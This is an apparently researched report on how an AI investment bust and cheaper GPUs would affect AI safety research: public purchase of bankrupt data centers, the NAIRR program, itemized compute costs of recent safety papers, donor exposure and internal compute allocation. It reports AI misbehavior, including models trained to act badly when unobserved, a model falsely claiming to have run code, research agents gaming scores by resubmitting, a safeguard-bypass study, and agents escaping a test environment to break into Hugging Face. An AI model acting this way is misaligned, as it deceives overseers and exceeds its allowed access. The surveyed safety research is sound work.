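Ramzanali models his proposal on the New Deal, when the US government set up services, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, that coexisted with private ones. He wants a similar public option for cloud computing. The proposal takes up only two pages of *After the AI Crash*, but it covers each step from purchase to use.

The sites would come from neoclouds and separate legal entities that each own a single data center. Hendrix said in an interview in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) that he worried most about these owners because they have so much debt compared with their assets. As they became insolvent, their buildings, servers and sometimes on-site power plants would come up for sale at steep discounts, in some cases at court-ordered auctions.

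Congress would authorize two kinds of public body to buy the bankrupt data centers: the federally funded research centers that already run large computers, chiefly the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the AI computing clusters that some states have set up. Ramzanali cautions these buyers against artificially bidding up prices.

Researchers would then get computing time through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that provides computing for AI research. He told Hendrix that the laboratories know how to manage data centers and NAIRR knows how to allocate compute, so the government would not have to develop either skill from scratch. This is the best part of the plan. The universities that bought dark fiber, by contrast, had to set up new organizations first.

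The proposal names no maximum price, annual budget or minimum site size. Its instruction not to bid prices up is also hard to follow in an auction, because a serious extra bidder tends to raise the price even if it loses. The simplest safeguard would be for the government to set a maximum bid in advance, based on expected rents, and drop out when the bidding passes it.

### Leasing and other routes

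Writing for the Center for Industrial Strategy in March 2026, Pranav Nathan and Melanie Hsieh proposed a Public Compute Redeployment Program. According to Ramzanali's summary, companies would lease their excess compute to government-owned computing systems. He mentions the program as a step Congress might take in addition to buying sites.

Leasing avoids several problems with buying at auction. The government could start as soon as companies had idle servers, without waiting for a bankruptcy. It would not own aging chips or a building, and it could stop paying when the lease ended. But researchers would lose the capacity when commercial demand recovered, unless the government had signed a long contract at the low price. If rents kept falling, that contract would soon look expensive.

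The terms of the lease would determine who benefited. Ramzanali told Hendrix he was worried about "slow" bailouts, in which the government overpays for a service under a long-term contract. A company leasing out chips that nobody else wanted would have a strong incentive to seek such a contract. If its servers were already switched on, the extra electricity for a new user would cost only about eight cents an hour, so the company would still gain from a rent well below the going rate.

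An earlier white paper from the same institute, written by Joel Dodge for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), was meant for a shortage. It looked at how the government could acquire GPUs through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers'. That priority would have been useful in March 2026, but it would not help after a bust, when there would be no waiting list for GPUs.

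The Trump administration's AI Action Plan favors markets over public ownership. It says that buying large amounts of compute often requires long contracts that most academics cannot afford, MeriTalk reports, and it suggests developing spot and forward markets like those for other commodities. A forward contract fixes the price of compute for later delivery, so a research group could lock in the low rents of a bust for an experiment planned for the following year. The group would still need the money, and standard contracts are easier to write for single servers than for a tightly connected cluster.

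Others would buy the power equipment and leave the chips. In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, MacCarthy (2025) wants federal, state and local agencies to start planning now to acquire distressed energy assets, an idea he takes from Arun's report. This fits KBRA and Feeley's view that most of the lasting value is in the power. Buying these assets would do little for researchers in the first years after a bust, but an agency that owned a site with a grid connection could install new chips there later.

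### The NAIRR pilot

NAIRR is still a pilot, run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. Lawfare, a site on law and security, reports that the government set it up with 26 corporate and nonprofit partners. Researchers apply for time on a mix of commercial clouds and publicly funded machines. The government also runs older scientific computing programs, such as the NSF's ACCESS and the Department of Energy's INCITE.

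The number of partners doesn't show how much compute researchers received, and much of the pilot depends on what companies choose to contribute. Ramzanali warns that after a crash companies could quickly cut their support for research, because it costs money and brings no immediate profit. That would be a serious weakness in a program that was supposed to expand during a bust. A solvent company with idle servers might well give away more time, though, because it would cost little, while a bankrupt one would need its creditors' consent.

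The pilot has also drawn criticism for helping large cloud companies. In 2021 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, objected to a plan to give researchers credits for commercial clouds because the money would further strengthen a few hyperscalers. A Stanford group thought that NAIRR might have to start with credits but should add publicly funded machines. Ramzanali cites both, and his proposed public cloud partly responds to them. Researchers with an urgent experiment would probably care more about getting GPUs than about who owned them.

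The CREATE AI Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would give NAIRR a lasting legal basis. The bill describes NAIRR's resources as a mix, which leaves room for both credits and public machines. It was still pending in March 2026, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Ramzanali's proposed purchases would need further authority for the laboratories and the state clusters, as well as a separate appropriation.

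CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, urged Congress in May to increase NAIRR's funding significantly because rising chip costs could price out researchers. The recommendation was a response to a shortage, but it would also make sense in a bust. At March 2026 prices, $1 million rents an eight-GPU H100 server for about 74 months, and at $1.20 per GPU-hour it would rent one for 145 months. With a larger budget, NAIRR could support more research as rents fell, without having to win an auction.

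Safety researchers would have to compete for that time. Ramzanali lists medicine, weather forecasting, energy and sustainable materials as public purposes for AI research, and his plan sets nothing aside for safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that governments consider attaching conditions to the use of public compute. Officials could write conditions that give priority to safety work or exclude some experiments.

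### Paying for electricity every year

A public buyer has to start paying running costs immediately. At 55 cents an hour per chip, 1,000 H100s cost $4.8 million a year to run. If rents had fallen to 70 cents an hour, running the chips for three years would cost nearly four times as much as buying them. The purchase would be easier to fund than the operation, because a politician can announce it once, while the running costs recur in every budget.

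On the other hand, the money would support many projects. Those 1,000 GPUs make up 125 servers, enough for 1,500 one-month projects a year if every server were always in use, or 1,200 if 20 percent were held back as spares. Each server-month would cost about $3,200 to run, compared with about $13,500 at the contract price of March 2026. The true running cost would be somewhat higher, because a site with hundreds of academic users needs more support staff than one with a single commercial tenant.

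Some sites are too large for any research program to take over whole. MacCarthy writes that a utility has approval to supply Meta's Louisiana site with up to 2.2 gigawatts. At the power use assumed earlier for an H100, including cooling, that would be enough for about 1.7 million of them, which would cost more than $8 billion a year to run. A neocloud's cluster of 1,000 to 5,000 GPUs would be a much better fit, and its owner is also more likely to fail than Meta.

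### Chips that age during the purchase

In a call hosted by The Capitol Forum (2026), an investigative news service, Scherer argued against bailouts, emphasizing how quickly GPUs lose their value. He estimated that each generation stays productive for two or three years, perhaps up to five or six. GPUs would also lose value during a slow public purchase.

H100 rents fell 57 percent between 2023 and 2025, or about 34 percent a year, which gives a rough idea of the cost of delay. At that rate, if an agency agreed on a price and then needed 12 months for legal approval, the chips would arrive worth about a third less than when it agreed to buy them. After a delay of 22 months, like the one before the universities' first fiber link, they would have lost more than half their value.

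Those losses in market value matter less to researchers, because an H100 that has lost half its resale value still runs the same experiment at the same speed. The failure records discussed earlier also give little support to the idea that chips physically last only two or three years. An old chip that is inexpensive to use is often good enough for studying a small or medium-sized open-weight model. It is much less useful for studying the largest new models, which need more memory and faster links.

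Governments are also slow for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputer specialist, argues in *Government's role in AI* that the state is unlikely to catch up with industry. He writes that governments often have to choose sites for political reasons, while companies look for space, power and cooling. Paying customers also press harder for new machines than public researchers, who can wait another six to twelve months if a supercomputer is late.

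A stranded data center would avoid part of this problem because a company has already chosen the site and connected it to the grid. Lockwood adds that 50 megawatts sounds big to the government but not to industry. On the assumptions used above, 50 megawatts would power about 39,000 H100s. A program that lets academics run many separate experiments can be useful without matching the largest AI companies.

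The chips would eventually need replacing. If Congress paid for the data center but not for new chips, the public cloud would shrink as its servers failed or became too expensive to run. A plan that ended after four or five years would be easier to defend than a promise of permanent capacity, and the agency could keep the site after that only if it had money for new chips.

### Sites built for one customer

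Many AI data centers have one main tenant, and some of those tenants have a guarantor. Hut 8 and Fluidstack are building an $8 billion site for Anthropic, and Google has guaranteed the financing, according to Ramzanali. Quinn Emanuel describes a similar $3.2 billion arrangement, in which Google backs a Fluidstack and TeraWulf project. If either tenant stopped paying, the lenders would turn to Google before considering an auction.

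Sites without a guarantor would therefore reach the market first. Most belong to smaller neoclouds that pay high interest because they have no strong customer. Some sites will have good clusters, but others will have weak networks, a mixture of chips or a location that no large tenant wanted. Low prices may not make up for such flaws. They did not in China's empty data centers, where customers found the chips hard to use.

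Converting a single-tenant site into a shared research service also takes work. One company can run all its jobs on a single private system, but a research service needs user accounts, separate storage, a way to allocate computing time, and security between users who may not trust each other. The national laboratories already do all of this, which is another reason to prefer them to a new agency. They would still need to inspect the site's network before bidding.

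### Who gets the government's money

The political objection is that a public purchase would rescue the failed company's lenders. Scherer distinguishes overt bailouts, such as the 2008 Wall Street rescue, from covert ones, which he says are easy to miss. On the Capitol Forum call, he warned that the government could divert Pentagon and infrastructure spending to buy AI assets that were losing value. He was describing an industry that seeks such deals, but his warning would also apply to a public cloud that paid too much for them.

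Opposition to bailouts was already well organized in 2026. In June, West (2026) urged the Senate Banking Committee to prevent a bailout. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that one has already begun, through tax subsidies, direct investments and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. Ramzanali agrees that Congress should not bail out AI firms or their lenders. If the government did give a company financial relief, he would want the public to get something of equal value, such as equity.

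A public purchase after a bankruptcy differs from a bailout because the company fails first and its shareholders normally lose their investment. The government then buys an asset that somebody was going to buy anyway, and the lenders get the auction price, which is likely to be less than they are owed. Scherer opposes bailouts but refers readers to *After the AI Crash* for a fuller set of policies.

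That defense works if the government pays at most slightly more than the next bidder would have offered. Suppose a lender is owed $30 million on a cluster and the best private offer is $12 million. If a laboratory wins with $12.5 million, the lender gets $500,000 more than it would have without the government. If the laboratory pays $25 million because politicians have already announced the new research center, the extra $13 million is a bailout. The lenders may also attract sympathy, because some of the money in private credit comes from pension funds and life insurers. Scherer would directly help people who lost savings, without raising the price of GPUs.

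Scherer's proposed merger rules could also make a public purchase cheaper. He wants regulators to stop the technology giants from buying neoclouds in a fire sale, although officials have often relaxed antitrust rules for failing companies. Without bids from the giants, a laboratory would face less competition and creditors would recover less. Lenders would expect this, however, and could charge small neoclouds even more for loans.

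## How much compute safety research uses, and what limits it

A public cluster of 1,000 H100s could supply about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year. Most of the safety papers discussed below used fewer than 2,500 GPU-hours, so in principle one such cluster could serve thousands of similar projects each year. But safety researchers also need salaries, technical help and access to the models they want to study.

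### Testing a model through a paid interface

Many safety researchers never rent a GPU. To evaluate a model, they send it test questions or tasks and grade the replies. Outsiders usually reach the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), a paid service that the developer runs. The developer charges by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, with a higher price for tokens the model generates than for tokens sent to it.

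If a researcher sends 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens and gets replies of the same length, the test costs $90 at assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Using a second model to grade the replies might add $45. For a larger but simpler job, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports an actual cost of about $300 to have Claude Sonnet write some 840,000 short labels.

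Testing agents costs far more, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads about 5 million tokens in one attempt, which costs about $15. Running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $7,600, though developers usually charge less for text the model has just read.

Cheaper GPUs would cut these bills only if developers lowered their prices, and they would have little need to. GPU rent at $3 an hour is at most about 12 percent of what developers could earn by selling access to leading models, according to the SemiAnalysis estimate mentioned earlier. If rents halved and a developer passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by about 6 percent. A bust could still push API prices down by making developers compete harder for customers. Prices for open-weight models would follow rents more closely, since any hosting company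 can offer them.

### Looking inside an open-weight model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out how it produces its answers. They need the model's weights, or parameters, so those outside the company that built it mostly study open-weight models. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept a person can recognize.

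*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) itemizes its compute. Training four large autoencoders took about 48 H100-hours, training 12 smaller ones took 36, and training 35 more on artificial data took fewer than 20. Testing the first two groups at successive stages of training took far more, 500 to 650 H100-hours. The whole project used two to three times the itemized total, roughly 1,200 to 2,250 H100-hours. Each experiment ran on a single H100, so the project did not need a tightly connected cluster.

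*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that its experiments took 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, not counting exploratory runs. The self-interpretation project used much less, 180 to 220 A100-hours. It trained small add-ons that let a language model describe its own internal activity in words. An add-on for a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters took four to six hours on one A100, while one for a 70-billion-parameter model took nine to 15 hours on three, so the compute needed rises quickly with the size of the model studied.

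### Training a flawed model on purpose

Safety researchers also build models with a known flaw, called model organisms, to test whether detection methods work. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five such models from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Each behaved badly only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. One did not mention obvious dangers, and another flattered the user by ignoring flaws in their reasoning. Training these five and five matching models without the flaws took 33.4 H100-hours in total, which would cost about $92 at the mid-September rent of $2.75 an hour.

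Kane and colleagues tried ten ordinary ways of tricking the models into revealing the flaw, but the flawed and sound models showed signs of it equally often. The team then trained each model on blatant examples of the bad behavior while allowing only a small fraction of its parameters to change. A model that already had the flaw learned the behavior faster than its sound counterpart.

The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. An open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sometimes claims to have run code when it did not. When the team let only 5 percent of the trainable parameters change, this behavior reached 64 percent of the level it reached when all of them could change. For two behaviors the model had never shown, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit,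 so its practical value is still uncertain. The work for the whole paper took about 541 GPU-hours on rented machines, which would cost roughly $1,500 if all the GPUs were H100s.

Experiments on larger models use up a compute budget faster, which can limit how often researchers repeat them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained flawed models of 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each, from different random starting points, to check that the results were not due to chance. They trained their 70-billion-parameter models only once, "due to compute constraints".

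### Alignment research by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten failures in AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and shared their scores. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200. A separate program ran the tests so that the agents never saw the questions, and it rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

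The agents worked for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each in API fees, or up to about $960 for five agents. If each agent had an H200 to itself throughout, they would use 240 GPU-hours, adding $1,200 at $5 an hour. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same tests, with up to eight hours per idea. Two ideas could cost $2,400, compared with about $2,160 for a full run by the agents.

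The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by chance.

Two longer experiments used far more compute. In each, 12 agents had eight H100s apiece for seven days and worked on ten failures at once in a larger model:

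*12 agents × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × 7 days = 16,128 H100-hours*

That comes to about $44,000 in rent and $8,000 in API fees, not counting the machines that scored the results. The extra time did not always help. On the larger, 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method about 80 hours before the end, and none of their next 112 attempts beat it.

### What half-price GPUs would change

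The table prices each project at autumn 2026 rents: $2.75 an hour for an H100, $5 for an H200, and $1.02 to $1.58 for an A100. It leaves out salaries and API fees.

| Project | GPU-hours | Rent | At half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small models, five flawed (Kane and colleagues) | 33 | $92 | $46 |
| Self-interpretation add-ons (*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*) | 180–220 | $180–350 | $90–175 |
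| One failure, five agents, 48 hours (Chen and colleagues) | 240 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Whole hidden-behavior paper (Kane and colleagues) | 541 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Autoencoder tests (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) | 1,200–2,250 | $3,300–6,200 | $1,650–3,100 |
| Feature comparison (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) | 1,000–1,200 | $5,000–6,000 | $2,500–3,000 |
| Ten failures, 12 agents, one week (Chen and colleagues) | 16,128 | $44,400 | $22,200 |

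Most of these projects would become cheaper, but they were often already affordable. A group that can find $3,000 for GPUs can often find $6,000, especially when it is already paying several people for months. The week-long agent run is the clearest exception. If API fees stayed the same, its total cost would fall from about $52,000 to $30,000, which some small grants could cover.

Africa and Mani's 70-billion-parameter models fall in between. At half price, the same money would pay for two training runs of each model instead of one. The price would have to drop by 80 percent for it to pay for five runs of each, the number they gave their smaller models.

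In general, repeating experiments may be the best use of extra compute. Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, such as the forum where agents shared results, by removing one at a time. They ran each version only once, and the differences were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Cheaper GPUs would let a team repeat such a test ten times and find out which differences are real. With more compute, agents might also try other kinds of training. Few of them proposed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and reward, because it is hard to do in 30 minutes on one GPU.

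Many academics do not rent GPUs, so lower rental prices would not help them directly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs like those used in the papers could repeat all of Kane and colleagues' work in under six days, the largest interpretability project in about 23 days, and the week-long agent run in 168 days. Many university GPUs are older and have less memory, so some of the experiments would not fit on them.

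### The clusters safety researchers already use

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, lets safety researchers use a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for free. A fast network connects the cluster's 32 eight-GPU servers, so a team can train one model across several of them. At autumn rental prices, 256 A100s would cost $2.3 million to $3.5 million a year.

The cluster supported 77 safety papers in 2024, by CAIS's count. Past users include a team that found an automatic way around the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, and another that built a lie detector for language models. The cluster has a theoretical capacity of 2.24 million GPU-hours a year, or about 29,000 per paper in 2024, which is more than ten times what most of the papers in the table used. Some of the time must have gone to failed runs, unfinished projects and idle machines, and some projects were probably larger,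 so published totals are likely to understate what researchers need.

Demand has exceeded what CAIS can offer. In April 2025 its application form was closed to new requests, with a note that capacity was limited and that applications were mainly for professors. By September 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they held a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. Approved users join a queue that favors smaller jobs and groups that have used less time. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* limits each job to 48 hours unless staff agree to more, and warns that reserving GPUs may be impossible in the weeks before conference deadlines. Cheap second-hand A100s would directly relieve this kind of shortage because CAIS already has the staff and software to run them.

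Britain has much larger public machines, but safety researchers share them with other users. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which formally opened in July 2025, has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and Cambridge has a smaller machine called Dawn. One call for proposals, for AI in science rather than AI safety, offered allocations of 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours. The smaller allocation would cover 12 of the week-long agent runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supports outside alignment research with grants and access to compute through its Alignment Project.

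Some universities have many GPUs of their own. Harvard's Kempner Institute has 144 A100s and 384 H100s, twice as many GPUs as CAIS, and lends professors up to 64 of them for up to 30 days. The largest loan provides 46,080 GPU-hours, enough for nearly three week-long agent runs. But access is uneven between universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities were about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. If the government added surplus GPUs to the same programs without changing the rules, these universities would probably get most of the time on them.

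AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have also given outside researchers free API credits. Researchers can use these to run evaluations, but not to study the model's internals. In a bust, companies might expand or end both these credits and their contributions to NAIRR.

### People, technical support and closed models

Compute is only loosely related to a paper's influence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the GPUs reported in 13,921 language processing papers from 2020 to 2025. Papers with more GPUs tended to get more citations, but total computing power explained little of the difference in citations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which surveyed researchers about their own projects, similarly found that access to fast chips probably helps where large experiments are possible, though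 groups with less compute also produced highly cited papers. Neither study is limited to safety research, and both leave out projects that researchers never started for lack of GPUs.

Even when agents do the experiments, people have to decide what is worth testing and whether to trust a result. Before Chen and colleagues admitted a benchmark, a set of test questions with a scoring rule, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model replies by hand. They also searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of those 39, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, so agents of this kind have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each test takes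 longer and progress would probably be slower.

Even so, agents could make researchers' time less of a limit on problems that are easy to measure. One researcher with a good benchmark and 96 GPUs can now test hundreds of ideas in a week. If much of safety research starts to work this way, compute will take a larger share of its budget and cheap GPUs will matter more.

Technical support is scarce too. CAIS has a dedicated team that helps users, keeps copies of popular models ready and fixes jobs that get stuck in the queue. A university that bought 32 used servers at a bankruptcy sale would need to hire engineers to do the same work. AI companies compete for those engineers, although layoffs in a bust could make them easier to hire.

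Surplus GPUs would not give outside researchers access to the inner workings of closed models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, partly because a rival or a criminal could copy them. Outsiders can question these models through an API but can't inspect their internal activity. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this restriction matters. They trained small detector networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each detector's access to the model's internals, the number of questions it could use and the detector's size.

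Goyal and colleagues found that access mattered most for catching a developer who reports a false answer to hide a flaw. For detecting lies by language models, one layer of the model's internal activity was crucial and further layers added little. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, the number of questions and the size of the detector mattered more than access. The study is much better evidence about access than about the need for rented GPUs, because it defines compute as the size of the detector, and its largest detector had only 200,000 parameters, few enough to train on a laptop.

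Investigating an accident can depend even more on access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and more GPUs would not have removed either limit.

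### When donations fall along with rents

A bust that makes GPUs cheaper could also leave safety groups with less money. The effect of a lower price on the cost of a project depends on how much of its budget goes to compute:

*new cost = old cost × (1 − compute's share × fall in price)*

If compute is 20 percent of a safety research project's cost and the price of compute halves, the project costs 10 percent less. The same funding would then pay for 11 percent more projects, but if funding falls by more than 10 percent, researchers can afford fewer projects than before. If compute is 80 percent of the cost, the same price drop makes the project cost 40 percent less, and funding can fall by up to 40 percent before the number of projects drops.

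The table shows how many projects a funder could support after the price of compute halves, starting from 100.

| Fall in funding | Compute is 20% of cost | Compute is 80% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 167 |
| 10% | 100 | 150 |
| 20% | 89 | 133 |
| 40% | 67 | 100 |
| 50% | 56 | 83 |

Most of the projects above are closer to the 20 percent case, and some are well below it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* reports survey results in which the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. If each contributor worked half-time and cost $100,000 a year, their time would cost about $67,000. With another $1,500 for GPUs, as in Kane and colleagues' paper, compute would be 2 percent of the total. Even the most expensive interpretability project in the table would spend about 8 percent on GPUs. For projects like these, free compute would not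 make up for a 10 percent cut in funding.

The week-long agent run is closer to the 80 percent case. If it took two months of one researcher's time, costing about $17,000, GPUs and API fees would make up about three-quarters of the total cost. Halving GPU rents would cut that total by only about a third, because the API fees and salary would stay the same.

How far funding would fall depends partly on who provides it. Several major donors to AI safety made their fortunes in companies that a bust would hit:

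- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long been one of the largest funders of safety research.
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy. Its safety grantees are the only new outside users CAIS was admitting in September 2025.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

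Founders and employees of Anthropic have also pledged to give away part of their wealth, much of which is presumably in the company's shares. Their giving would be the most exposed to a bust, because Anthropic sells only AI, while Meta and Alphabet would still have their advertising businesses.

These histories show where the money came from but not how much of it is still in AI shares, since donors may have sold some. As a rough calculation, suppose AI shares lose half their value and donors reduce their giving in proportion to their lost wealth. A donor with a quarter of their wealth in AI shares would give 12.5 percent less, which is enough to mean funding fewer projects that spend 20 percent of their budgets on compute. A donor with three-quarters of their wealth in AI shares would give 37.5 percent less, but if they funded compute-heavy projects, they could still support slightly more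 of them than before.

Donors can keep giving when share prices fall. A foundation can spend more of its capital in a bad year, and a donor who expects cheap GPUs could set money aside for them now. But funding can also stop suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised, including some for AI safety. Government grants depend less on share prices, though an economy-wide crash would also strain public budgets.

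### Safety teams inside AI companies

Safety researchers at AI companies can study closed models, and they compete with colleagues for GPUs instead of renting them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) models this competition over an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The modeled company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, which makes models stronger, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from.

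Safety research in the model builds knowledge that reduces the risk of losing control of AI. Half of the learning comes without dedicated compute, for example from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the compute:

*speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)*

Tripling the share to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by about 37 percent. The services customers get also scale with the square root of their compute, so each further cut hurts them more than the last. If a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of their services over the period, a constant split can cut their share of the compute to 35.2 percent and raise safety research's share to 14.8 percent.

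Taking the compute from capability research instead delays stronger models. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to existing models. Customers lose too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will eventually free up. Gan calculates that taking compute from customers causes the smaller loss if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the period is over. Below that share, they gain less from the period ending early, and taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss.

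In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from customers and spending most of the extra safety compute early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. This result is not a forecast, because the 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed or fitted much of the rest. The comparison between the two sources of compute is more useful than the probabilities.

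Anthropic's figures suggest that actual companies may differ from the scenario. By Gan's reading, safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, and paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending, depending on the set of accounts. That leaves at least 62 to 73 percent for other uses. Gan finds that once capability research takes more than 64 percent, it is the cheaper source of compute for safety, even if customers could use everything it gave up. But the 62 to 73 percent also includes internal use, so Anthropic's capability research may take less than 64 percent.

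Gan does not model a bust. In his scenario, the company's compute doubles every six months, and customers use all of their share at the start. But his formula for customer services limits how much compute customers can use, so it can also be applied to a fall in demand. If customers needed only 30 percent of the company's compute, another 15 percent would sit idle. Moving ten percentage points of that idle compute to safety would triple safety's share to 15 percent and speed up learning by 37 percent, without taking anything from customers. At full demand, a slightly smaller increase in safety's share reduced customer services by 11.5 percent.

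Capability researchers would want the idle GPUs too. If they got all 15 points, their share would rise from 50 to 65 percent and, by Gan's formula, research would speed up by about 14 percent. Gan assumes a regulator that forbids capability research from going above its starting share, but no such rule binds real companies. A company with falling revenue may see a stronger model as its best chance of winning customers back, in which case safety research would gain little from the idle capacity.

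A bust would also lengthen the delay caused by cutting capability research. In Gan's scenario, halving capability research's share of compute delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, because the company keeps adding compute and partly catches up. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. Companies would probably resist such cuts more strongly if new chips had stopped arriving.

A company might give up some of its idle capacity before anyone could use it. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between uses, but it rents much of that pool, and from early 2027 it can cancel its SpaceX contract. A company would rather end a lease than leave the chips idle. Safety teams would have a better chance of getting GPUs that the company owns or has to keep paying for, since using them would add little to its costs.

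In one example of work that such GPUs could do, Chen and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. On the measure they used, the best set closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's behavior and perfect behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Outsiders could not have run the experiment, however cheaply they could rent GPUs, because they had no access to the early version. A company with idle GPUs could run many such searches at once if it still employed enough safety researchers to choose the tests and check the results.

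## Whether cheap compute spreads dangerous capabilities

Lower GPU rents would only affect what careless developers and people who mean harm can do if the price of compute limits them now. It does limit some of them, but a criminal can already run a capable open-weight model for a few dollars, and a large government can usually pay the going rate.

### The access effect and the performance effect

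*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) studies what happens as it gets cheaper to train a model of a given quality. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2022 the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

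Costs fell because chips performed more operations per dollar and because better algorithms needed fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one formula:

*performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))*

The function fₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance (the performance effect), which benefits the richest developers along with everyone else.

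Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. A developer that spends heavily to advance the frontier reaches it first. As costs fall, a company with a moderate budget follows, and eventually an individual does too, but by then the leader has a much stronger model. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at the leading developers. This gives governments and companies time to prepare before others catch up.

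Leading developers keep their advantage over smaller ones only until performance reaches a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits, for example, has been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer improves it noticeably.

Some specialized models are cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could help develop biological weapons. That much compute costs a few hundred dollars at most, so a bust could hardly make it affordable to many more people.

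### A price that falls once

Pilz and colleagues describe costs that fall year after year, whereas a bust would make each operation cheaper once, without improving any algorithm. If the ImageNet cost in their examples fell 200-fold in four years, it halved about every six months, and Mosaic's claim implies a halving about every seven. At those rates, a developer whose rent halved would gain roughly as much as it would by waiting half a year. A fall from $2.75 an hour to the floor of about 55 cents would be worth 15 to 17 months of waiting.

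Developers could also lose that gain if rents rose, as they did in early 2026, whereas gains from better algorithms last. But any model trained and released while compute was cheap would stay in circulation after rents recovered.

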